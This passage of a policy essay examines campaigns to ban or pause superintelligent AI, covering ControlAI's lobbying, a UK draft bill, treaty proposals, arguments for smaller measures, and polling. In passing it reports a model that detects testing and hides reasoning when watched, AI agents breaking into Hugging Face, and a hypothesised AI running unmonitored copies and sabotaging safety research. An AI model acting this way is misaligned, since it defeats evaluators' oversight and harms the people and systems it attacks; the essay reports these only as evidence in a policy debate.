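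By May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met had signed the statement. By February 2026, she had given 140 first briefings and the statement had more than 100 supporters, according to her *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. The latest detailed count, by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, is 125 supporters on 5 May 2026, with 93 in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5% of politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting.

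A little over 160 meetings had taken place by then, which at that rate would account for fewer than 80 signatures. So many of the 125 must have signed by email or decided before anyone briefed them. This fits García Martínez's account, in which the first ten supporters were the hardest to get and the next thirty or forty came steadily, one briefing at a time. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and each new name took less work.

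This is the herd behaviour that Fournes describes in his example of fund managers. ControlAI overcame it because politicians who were nervous about being alone could see that forty colleagues had already signed. PauseAI assumes that this reassurance has to come from voters, but colleagues' support was enough to get signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers have also sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians. lgonza attributes only about five to ten signatures to them, or at most one per thousand emails, though some of the emails may have made a later meeting easier to get.

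### What the count leaves out

lgonza and the co-author belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They disclose this, and they published their method so that others could criticise it. They compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, and found only two that recruited parliamentarians about as fast or faster.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time taken | Staff working on Parliament | What came of it |
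|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 | Two Lords debates, one proposed amendment |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 parliamentarians | About 5½ years | 1–2 | No law so far |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 | Contributed to the Brexit referendum |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3½ years | 10–20 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

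Three people did well to get 125 names, but the two campaigns in the table that changed something large also had broad public support. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask, and over a hundred organisations joined its coalition. The People's Pledge worked on an issue where 61% of the public already agreed with it, and it organised local referendums. lgonza acknowledges that sign-ups aren't policy and that both campaigns also built support among ordinary voters. The evidence lgonza presents is therefore strong support for PauseAI's side of the argument.

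The count also doesn't show who the signatories are. In May about 46 of them were MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers and peers, but ministers control most of Parliament's time and decide which bills go forward. Between late 2024 and late 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with ministers. ControlAI had about one, though it has also briefed the prime minister's office.

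ControlAI's statement is also milder than its reputation. Signatories note that leading scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a priority. They agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and they ask Britain to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI, but they don't ask for a ban. The promise comes from Labour's 2024 manifesto, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) points out, so a Labour MP who signed was asking for party policy.

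García Martínez writes that as parliamentarians understood the issue better, her team at ControlAI could move on to the case for a ban. By December 2025, some MPs were calling for a ban in debates and newspaper articles.

### Miotti's argument against slowing down

In September 2026, Andrea Miotti, the founder and head of ControlAI, argued for prohibition in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, published on a British radio station's website. He describes superintelligence as swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. He says it would threaten every country, whichever one built it. He argues that governments should ban superintelligence but leave other AI alone, because it is vital for defence, science and the economy. This position is convenient for politicians, who can support it and still welcome new AI companies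 to their constituencies.

When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for pacing, Miotti replied that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat at hand". If a company is building something it can't control, taking five years instead of three only delays the result.

"Nothing" seems too strong, because two extra years might let researchers learn how to control such systems, or let diplomats finish the international agreement Miotti wants, which he admits is ambitious. His objection is stronger against pacing as a permanent policy, since slowing development only delays the same outcome unless somebody uses the time.

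Defining superintelligence as uncontrollable causes a different problem. Hardly anyone will defend superintelligence in that sense, but a chief executive could endorse Miotti's ban and then say it doesn't apply to the company's own very powerful system because that system will be controllable. To rule this out, Miotti must also claim that nobody knows how to control such a system. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* does state that no method exists. Many of the people building frontier AI think they will find one in time, and much of the disagreement about a ban is over whether they are right.

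On China, Miotti argues that an American ban would need a foreign policy to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. He would start with agreements between pairs of countries, and he doesn't want a global regulator. Western control over the chip supply would help to verify the agreements, and "credible deterrence" would back them up. He doesn't explain what the deterrent would be, which is an important omission if the country being deterred has nuclear weapons.

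### Thirty words and a treaty

The Future of Life Institute's 30-word statement of October 2025 calls for the same ban on developing superintelligence, but only until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in.

The signatories include Hinton and Bengio and, according to Miotti, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. They would struggle to agree on most laws, but the statement is a single sentence and there was little in it to dispute. It isn't yet a specific request, because it doesn't say who should impose the prohibition.

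Stuart Russell, who also signed the statement, said it was not a ban, or even a moratorium, in the usual sense, but a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers think it could cause human extinction. That is a fair reading, since a drug regulator also keeps a medicine off the market until its maker shows that it is safe. But a drug company knows which agency will decide and what sort of trial it needs to run. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how much public support is enough, so a company facing those two conditions might see little difference from a permanent ban.

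Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer and former minister, wants Britain to promote the idea abroad. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he argues that governments have managed harder things. They agreed to reduce nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, and 98% of countries have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. He adds that Britain has regulated powerful technologies before they were fully developed, citing its rules on in vitro fertilisation in the 1990s. That example is fairly weak, because Parliament passed the rules twelve years after the first IVF birth. The arms treaties also dealt with weapons that governments already had and could recognise, whereas a treaty on superintelligence would have to stop something that nobody has built, while companies expect to make a fortune from the work leading up to it.

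MIRI's researchers published the fullest version of such a treaty in November 2025. They propose a coalition led jointly by the United States and China, whereas Miotti's plan starts with Western leverage. Members would forbid training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. They would also track AI chips, put all but the smallest clusters in monitored facilities, and restrict research that could get around the limits. Much of the text deals with verification, since neither side would trust the other.

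People could keep using existing models, but the ceiling on training compute is about a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Every frontier company would immediately have to stop training models above that ceiling. MIRI thinks nobody knows how close the dangerous systems are, so it leaves a wide margin. A legislator who hears "ban superintelligence and leave other AI alone" might be surprised by how much has to stop.

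### What the British bill would do

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, went through ControlAI's whole sequence in under a year. In December 2025 he asked the government to keep its manifesto promise. In March 2026 he proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would have given ministers the power to order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI had helped to draft the amendment, and eleven MPs co-sponsored it. ControlAI wrote in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that this might be the first time a law defined superintelligence. In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.

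ControlAI wrote that bill too, with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, according to its *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Most of what follows comes from the full draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI published before the bill reached Parliament, so some details may have changed.

The draft defines superintelligence by its effects. A system counts if it could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes almost the same words from the bill as introduced. The Los Angeles Times reported that the American bill also covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability.

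The British definition doesn't require anyone to measure intelligence, and a company can't escape it by training a dangerous model with less computing power than a legal limit. But nobody can be sure a system could defeat the army until it is in a position to try. A law that banned only such systems would apply too late, so the draft also restricts what it calls precursors.

| Type of precursor | What the draft lists | What would happen |
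|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power | Major suppliers would record who uses it and report suspicious use |
| Skills | Hacking, harmful manipulation, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, each without meaningful human direction | Developers would have to take set precautions to avoid material improvements |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Doing it intentionally would be a crime |

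The Home Secretary could add to each list. Someone who intentionally developed superintelligence, or recklessly risked doing so, could go to prison for life. A company could pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would take its models and normally destroy them. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research.

Suppose a company in London is training a better programming assistant. A model that is good at finding faults in software will probably be good at exploiting them. Under the draft, the company would have to take precautions even with ordinary skills that might carry over into hacking. If the model became materially better at autonomous hacking, a court would presume that the company had run a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had failed to consider that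 risk properly, or had gone ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped. A careful lawyer might advise the company not to train the model.

Automated research raises the same question. Companies already use AI to help build their next models, and the AI Security Institute told the prime minister in November that this trend was speeding up, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The draft would still allow much of this work. The crime covers AI systems that materially influence the aims or methods of research when no person has approved those aims and methods before each main stage. An engineer who approves a plan and lets an AI system write the code would not commit the crime, at least until the system started changing the plan.

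The bill would not affect a program that reads X-rays, as Miotti says, but it might stop a lot of frontier AI development in Britain. Supporters can reasonably say that preventing superintelligence requires this. They should probably say so more often, because some MPs may think they are backing a ban only on something that doesn't exist yet.

The draft wouldn't reach a company that did all of its work in California. It relies on a duty to seek an international ban to cover such companies. Ministers would have to help convene at least one ministerial meeting on the ban every six months and report to Parliament each year on the progress of the talks. Until other countries followed, a British company might move its researchers abroad, though ControlAI could fairly answer that a government has to start somewhere.

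The text also needs some corrections before it is a finished bill. For example, the clause that sets the fine for ignoring the precautions cites the wrong subsection, one about the Home Secretary's duty to review them, but this would be easy to fix.

### What happened in Parliament

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government refused to support it the same day, but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

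Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They asked him to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, lists fifteen former ministers and a former head of the civil service among the signatories. They ranged from John McDonnell on the Labour left to Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister. The government answered that the bill was not the right approach.

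The letter helps show how firm the earlier support was. In May, 93 members of the two Houses had signed the milder statement. If everyone who signed the letter came from that group, about three quarters of the 93 were willing to move from regulation to a ban. The share is lower if some of the letter's signatories were new. The result is still better than a sceptic would have predicted, and it came in the week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, when the subject was receiving wide news coverage.

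The bill was due to return to the House of Commons on 13 November for its second reading, the first stage at which MPs can debate a bill's general purpose. It probably got no debate. On 18 November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a coming debate, led by a Plaid Cymru MP, as the first of its kind. This is weak evidence, because MPs had already discussed AI safety in Westminster Hall and the newspaper was using "first" loosely. But these bills usually get no debate. Most of them wait at the bottom of a Friday's list, and if the House runs out of time, one MP can block them by calling out "object".

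### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has tried the method with even fewer people in Canada, where one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, according to lgonza. Parliamentary committees then held hearings on superintelligence. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* credits the hearings to ControlAI's work and lists witnesses from ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute.

lgonza writes that the meetings also led to a new Canadian campaign for a prohibition. ControlAI reported that by August 2026 more than 30 Canadian lawmakers supported its work on superintelligence. If the staff member had met all of these supporters, they would make up about three in ten of the lawmakers met, close to the rate in Britain's first months. The figures are rough, but they suggest that the British results didn't depend on one persuasive person in London.

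In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with little more than one full-time worker. It has shown a draft ban to offices in both parties. It also wrote the text for 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page that helps Americans call their representatives about a bill that would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models. ControlAI evidently doesn't think backing a smaller measure weakens the case for a ban.

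### Whether cheap signatures can change anything

A sceptic can say that all this amounts to some signatures and a dead bill. Signing takes a politician an afternoon at most. The MEP in PauseAI's imaginary meeting might well have signed something too, and then gone back to doing nothing. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills like this one very rarely become law, because Parliament gives them so little time.

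The first supporters of ControlAI's statement mainly risked looking odd. When ControlAI showed the statement to staffers and MPs, they all said that nobody would sign a text with the word "extinction" in it. The risk shrank with each new name, so the hundredth signature is much weaker evidence of a politician's commitment than the fifth was.

ControlAI's allies don't claim that the bill will pass on its own. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) explains that MPs often propose such bills to draw attention to an issue. Before introducing his bill, Sobel argued that it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep". The idea is that each signature, debate and failed bill makes a ban a little more respectable to discuss, until a minister can propose a partial ban and seem moderate.

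Several events fit the case for taking a drafted ban to legislators. The House of Lords debated an international moratorium in January 2026. In November a Commons committee called for an AI safety law and a regulator with the power to pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. On 30 November Burnham told another committee that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails" that he wants the G20 to agree on, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. He refused the September letter's request to support a ban, but has done a weaker version of what it requested at the G20.

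It's hard to know how much of this to credit to ControlAI, because a prime minister could have reached the same four guardrails without meeting anyone from the group. Burnham had other reasons, including the warning from his own AI Security Institute and evidence that AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry that month. He told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since he took office in July, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The select committee had also heard from former company employees.

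ControlAI can reasonably claim that it had prepared politicians to respond when Coxon resigned. A drafted bill was already before Parliament and dozens of politicians knew what it was about, which is presumably why 70 of them could sign a letter within days. PauseAI was telling its supporters at the time that it couldn't absorb all its new volunteers. A list of briefed legislators seems to have worked better than a network of local groups for reacting quickly to an event.

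The Big Ask shows how much further a campaign has to go after MPs lend their names. Most of its 412 MPs had only signed a parliamentary motion, an even smaller commitment than signing ControlAI's statement. The decisive step came eighteen months after the campaign began, when 200,000 people had written letters and the government put a climate bill into its own programme. ControlAI reached eighteen months in the summer of 2026 without anything similar. The committee wants its AI safety law in the next parliamentary session, so ministers will soon have to decide whether to include the power to pause training.

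## The case for smaller measures first

If British ministers brought in an AI safety law next session that left out the power to pause training, campaigners for a pause would feel they had lost the part that mattered. Many people just as frightened of AI would be fairly pleased, because companies would have to report accidents and let inspectors in, and a later government could add the missing power.

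People who favor starting with smaller measures mostly work in safety research or policy. They tend to agree with PauseAI about the danger but disagree about what to ask for this year. They have four independent arguments, so refuting one rarely changes the mind of someone who accepts all four.

### A limited supply of goodwill

The most common argument is that people who worry about AI catastrophe have little political capital, the credibility that lets somebody ask an official for things. Governments and companies have committed themselves to a race, so nobody will grant a pause soon. Anyone who asks for one looks unreasonable, which makes it easy for officials to ignore that person's other ideas. Reporting rules, safety tests and better security inside the companies would do some good and use up far less goodwill. On this view, people who want results should ask for those measures and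 not mention a pause.

Opponents can use past calls for a pause against smaller measures. A lobbyist fighting a modest reporting bill can find its supporters' old remarks about a pause and tell legislators that those supporters really want to give up America's technological lead. Adding "but I'm willing to negotiate" to such a remark doesn't help much, since the lobbyist will leave that part out. Earlier alarms also hurt the campaigns. OpenAI delayed releasing its GPT-2 model in 2019 because of the harm it might do, and many people now remember both that delay and the 2023 letter as overreactions.

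Connor Leahy and his co-author Gabe say they have often met this reasoning among safety researchers, investors and politicians. These people think it would be great if AI progress stopped but decide that this is infeasible, so they argue for something milder and are "tactical" about the rest while avoiding outright lies. If everyone does this, a legislator who hears fifty experts ask for transparency reports will reasonably conclude that transparency reports are the right response to the danger. Campaigners therefore ask people who think a pause would be good, but doubt it will happen, to say publicly that it would be good. They don't ask anyone to endorse a pause they think would go badly.

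They also doubt that the milder proposals are worth the political capital. One donor who read several groups' policy papers in 2024 complained that some relied entirely on companies' goodwill for safety, while others wanted companies to appoint safety officers who couldn't overrule anyone. The donor thought that only one proposal, California's SB 1047 bill, would have stopped unsafe AI, but withdrew that claim when challenged.

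The claim that campaigners lose access to politicians by asking for a lot looks weaker than it did, given ControlAI's record in Westminster and its work in Washington on both a draft ban and the much smaller kill-switch bill. But ControlAI has mostly met backbenchers, who have little to lose by listening. The claim may still hold for ministers and White House staff, who have the power to grant what campaigners ask for and more reason to avoid people they find embarrassing.

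### Stopping alone

If the most careful AI company stops training, its customers and researchers move to its rivals, and less careful companies build dangerous AI at nearly the same date. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that OpenAI's rules account for this pressure. Since 2025, its safety framework has allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

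People often make the same argument about countries, particularly China. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart from one another or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. With a lead that short, American companies could not pause for long without losing it.

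The usual reply, that campaigners don't ask for a pause by one company or one country, is true of PauseAI, MIRI and Stop the AI Race but not of everybody. Sanders's bill would stop American development before any treaty existed. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiate. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing.

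A deeper reply is that stopping might be in each country's own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out when it would be. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

In their model, two countries each choose once between racing and pausing. A country that reaches superintelligence first and keeps control of it scores 1. The loser scores 1 − *W*, where *W* runs from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the winner raced, there is a 15% chance that it loses control, and then both countries suffer a cost *C*, whoever was to blame. A winner that paused to make its system safe runs no such risk, but pausing makes a country less likely to win. If its rival is pausing, a country does better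 to pause too when

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)q-1$$

Here *s*, the chance that a country that races and wins keeps control, is 0.85, and *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both countries make the same choice. *σ* measures uncertainty about the technology. The larger it is, the less a lead or a sprint guarantees victory.

If two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and *σ* is 0.1, the lower of the two values in the paper's graphs, then the right-hand side is about 1.6. A government should therefore join a mutual pause if it thinks losing control would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. To keep pausing while its rival races, it would need to think losing control was about 8.9 times as bad. Doubling *σ* lowers the two figures to about 0.8 and 2.2. The model gives four situations, depending on the value of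 *C* and how far ahead one country is.

| Name in the paper | How the countries see losing control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Bad, but not as bad as letting the rival win | Both race |
| Trust | Bad enough to pause if the other side does | Both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other |
| Subversion | Bad enough to stop the leader, which expects to win anyway, but not the country behind | The leader pauses and the other races |
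| Safe Harmony | So bad that racing never pays | Both pause |

The figure of 1.6, which sounds easy to reach for anyone who takes extinction seriously, applies to a kind of "pausing" that is closer to developing carefully than to stopping. With the numbers above, a country that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18% chance of getting there first. Without that chance, pausing against a racing rival is never the better choice, however large *C* is, because the rival's recklessness endangers everybody regardless. A mutual halt in which nobody collects the prize would require *C* to exceed about 5.7, assuming a world without superintelligence scores 0. So the paper gives decent support to a treaty and, read strictly, also supports the warning against stopping alone.

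Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium looks limited at present. They also admit that governments, unlike the players in their model, are not single rational actors, since an American president also has to think about the next election. They argue that governments' estimate of *C* is rising, and cite the summits and safety institutes set up since 2023. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that when Amodei proposed slowing down in September, Donald Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", which in the model's terms sets *W* at 1 and leaves out *C*.

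### Saving the pause for later

Some people would support a pause later, but not now. They think today's models can't take over the world, so pausing now would prevent little. They also think safety research goes best on models that resemble the dangerous ones, so a month's pause would be worth more when dangerous models are close. And they doubt that a pause could last long, because rivals would catch up and voters would lose patience. They conclude that if governments can manage only one pause of a year or so, it should come when it would help most.

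The practical version is a conditional pause, in which governments agree now that training will stop if a model passes a stated level of danger, and companies keep training models until then. This takes longer to explain than "pause AI", and companies have more ways to game it, but governments already enforce more complicated rules.

Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it has been harder to claim that current models are harmless. Amodei himself warned in September that within six to twelve months misaligned agents might build lasting botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Neither the break-in nor the warning proves that it is time for a pause, but people who want to save the pause for later should now be able to say roughly when it should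 start.

A conditional pause would probably be triggered by a test result, and tests are becoming less reliable for this purpose. According to Rodriguez, outside testers of OpenAI's Astra model found that it could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when it was told that someone was reading. The testers said they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. A conditional pause requires developers to stop when test results are inconclusive, as they were here.

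A related worry is that no obvious disaster will serve as a warning. An AI system trying to gain power might begin by running unmonitored copies of itself inside the company that developed it and quietly sabotaging safety research, neither of which would set off mass protests. Critics cite this against PauseAI's hope for a sudden event. The Hugging Face attack suggests that some warnings will be visible. Where the worry is justified, it is an equally strong objection to holding a pause in reserve, because people might not notice when the pause is needed.

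### Building the means to stop

The fourth argument is that smaller measures would put in place what a government needs to enforce a pause. It would need to know who owns the chips and who is training what, and it would need inspectors who can check and employees who can report a problem without losing their jobs. Legislators might agree to all of this now, even those who oppose a pause, and it would already be in place if they later changed their minds.

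PauseAI accepts much of this and calls it "Building the Pause Button". The disagreement is over whether anyone would then order a pause. Registers, tests and security standards don't slow development unless the law also requires work to stop at some point, and companies have already continued past several limits that people once called red lines.

American states have tried this approach. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and the state's attorney general could have asked a court to enforce this. Most of the big AI companies lobbied against the bill.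 Anthropic opposed the original version and got it weakened. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

A year later Newsom signed a smaller law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it forbids them to punish employees who raise the alarm. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's original text also forbade releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated dropped this ban. Illinois followed with SB 315. Neither California's law nor New York's lets the state halt development.

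Supporters of small measures can say that the modest bills passed while the ambitious one failed. Campaigners can answer that SB 1047 was itself a moderate bill that opponents still called extreme, and that the dropped clauses were the ones that might have stopped a dangerous model.

The surviving clauses also depend a lot on the companies' good faith. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another that it treats as the real one. He likes risk reports, which often reveal things that embarrass the companies, but he can't see how to specify one that would be hard for a determined company to game.

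### Pacing

In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece 2026). This is the fourth argument again, made by people inside the companies. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (thezvi), Mowshowitz read the letter as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown, and observed that the Hugging Face attack had since made many people far more alarmed.

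Amodei went further in his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that each company give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express notes that he ruled out a halt to training. He thought an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

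The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind welcomed the essay, but the two governments that matter most, those of the US and China, did not. Trump refused, and Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Later that month, Trump and six technology executives, including Amodei, signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and mostly concerns internal and external auditors, though it leaves room for regulation later. Trump has called this kind of arrangement "self-policing".

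Critics of the industry asked why the companies should set the pace at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei has since conceded part of this, writing in a second essay on 30 November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He also set out what he wanted in a law.

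He still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", but he also wrote that government should be able to block the release or training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. A government with that power could refuse every new frontier model until it was satisfied, which would be hard to tell apart from a pause. The proposal goes beyond anything in SB 53 or the White House accord, and campaigners could reasonably treat it as the most useful part of the essay.

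Anthropic's own measures are much smaller. It delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research carries on. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait would delay it by about two months. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, but even the largest is far short of Amodei's extra year or two.

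Anthropic says it used the delay to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports, so investors don't seem to have expected a slowdown to cost much.

Advocates of a pause disagree about whether this helps them. Lifland calls the second essay a step in the right direction and backs most of its proposals for legislation, but thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, and therefore a deal with China. Miotti's remark about pacing suggests that he sees it as a substitute for a pause, one that leaves the danger unchanged. Whether pacing helps may depend on what Congress passes. If the blocking power becomes law, a large part of the pause button will be in place. If legislators pass only audits and reports, companies will be able to say that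 they have already dealt with the problem.

### Whether asking for a pause does harm

Some critics call pause advocacy premature, and a few say it makes things worse. Their best evidence is that early warnings about AI's potential power helped inspire the founding and first funding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so people who wanted to prevent the AI race arguably helped start it. Telling governments that AI could overpower armies might likewise persuade defence ministries to build it.

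Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, has replied that this secret is out. ChatGPT has reached an enormous public, its makers openly say what they are trying to build, and investors have put billions into it. He's right that silence would achieve little now, but campaigners can still choose what to emphasise. An engineered virus is powerful too, but it would harm whoever released it along with everyone else, so governments have little reason to want one. Describing superintelligence that way is less likely to make it attractive than dwelling on its power.

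Another worry is that a pause would push research into secrecy. If governments stopped the companies but not their own armed forces, secret military projects might be ahead within a few years, and a treaty would then have to cover work that no state admits to. Some supporters of a pause would welcome even this, because small teams that can't publish or share results make slower progress than thousands of researchers who can. Neither side has much evidence. But the objection applies to a badly designed pause, and is mainly a reason to include military research in the treaty.

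Demanding a pause could still lose votes for smaller measures. Nat Purser, whose institute wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, told the Associated Press that she sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress, partly because the public has become more engaged. That is some evidence that campaigns for a pause haven't ruined the chances of smaller measures. Nobody seems to have measured the effect directly. ControlAI could start by checking its records, which should show whether the congressional offices that saw its draft ban became more or less willing to support the kill-switch bill.

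## How much poll support is worth to a legislator

Nat Purser's hopes for the next Congress depend on legislators caring what the public thinks about AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre in Chicago. In it, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. But people can answer a poll question in a few seconds and may not think about it again before the next election. A senator who voted for a pause would anger a rich industry, and would want to know how many of the 64% would remember that vote on election day.

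Majority support for slowing AI isn't new. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), which the consumer group Public Citizen compiled to press for regulation, lists an August 2023 YouGov poll in which 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down and a March 2026 Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that AI development needed to slow down. Congress didn't act on that support between the two polls, so poll majorities are probably not enough to make it act.

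### What the pollsters asked

Campaigners paid for some of the best-known polls. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published a survey in the same month as its statement against superintelligence. ControlAI commissioned YouGov to ask British adults about a ban. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that generally favours regulation, published *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), though the results are awkward for supporters of a pause.

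Other sponsors had less reason to want these answers. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which exists largely to keep America ahead of China in technology, and still found 80% in favour of safety rules even if they slow development. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* and Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) come from research organisations. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports a Fox News poll, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers one by CBS and YouGov. For Quinnipiac University's poll of September 2026, the results below come from Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, and the dates and sample come from 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선*.

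| Poll | Date and sample | Question, shortened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI | January 2025, 2,344 British adults | Ban the development of AI smarter than humans? | 60% in favour |
| Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project | April–May 2025, 3,128 US adults | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% rules, 9% speed |
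| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025, 1,509 US adults | Support or oppose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations exist? | 67% favour, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
| Future of Life Institute | Autumn 2025, 2,000 US adults | Pause advanced AI immediately until someone proves it safe? | Just under two thirds in favour |
| Fox News | December 2025, registered US voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China? | About 80% carefully, 20% rapidly |
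| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026, US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely US voters | Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Same survey | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |
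| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September 2026, 2,051 US adults | How should AI development proceed? | Most wanted to slow it but not stop it |
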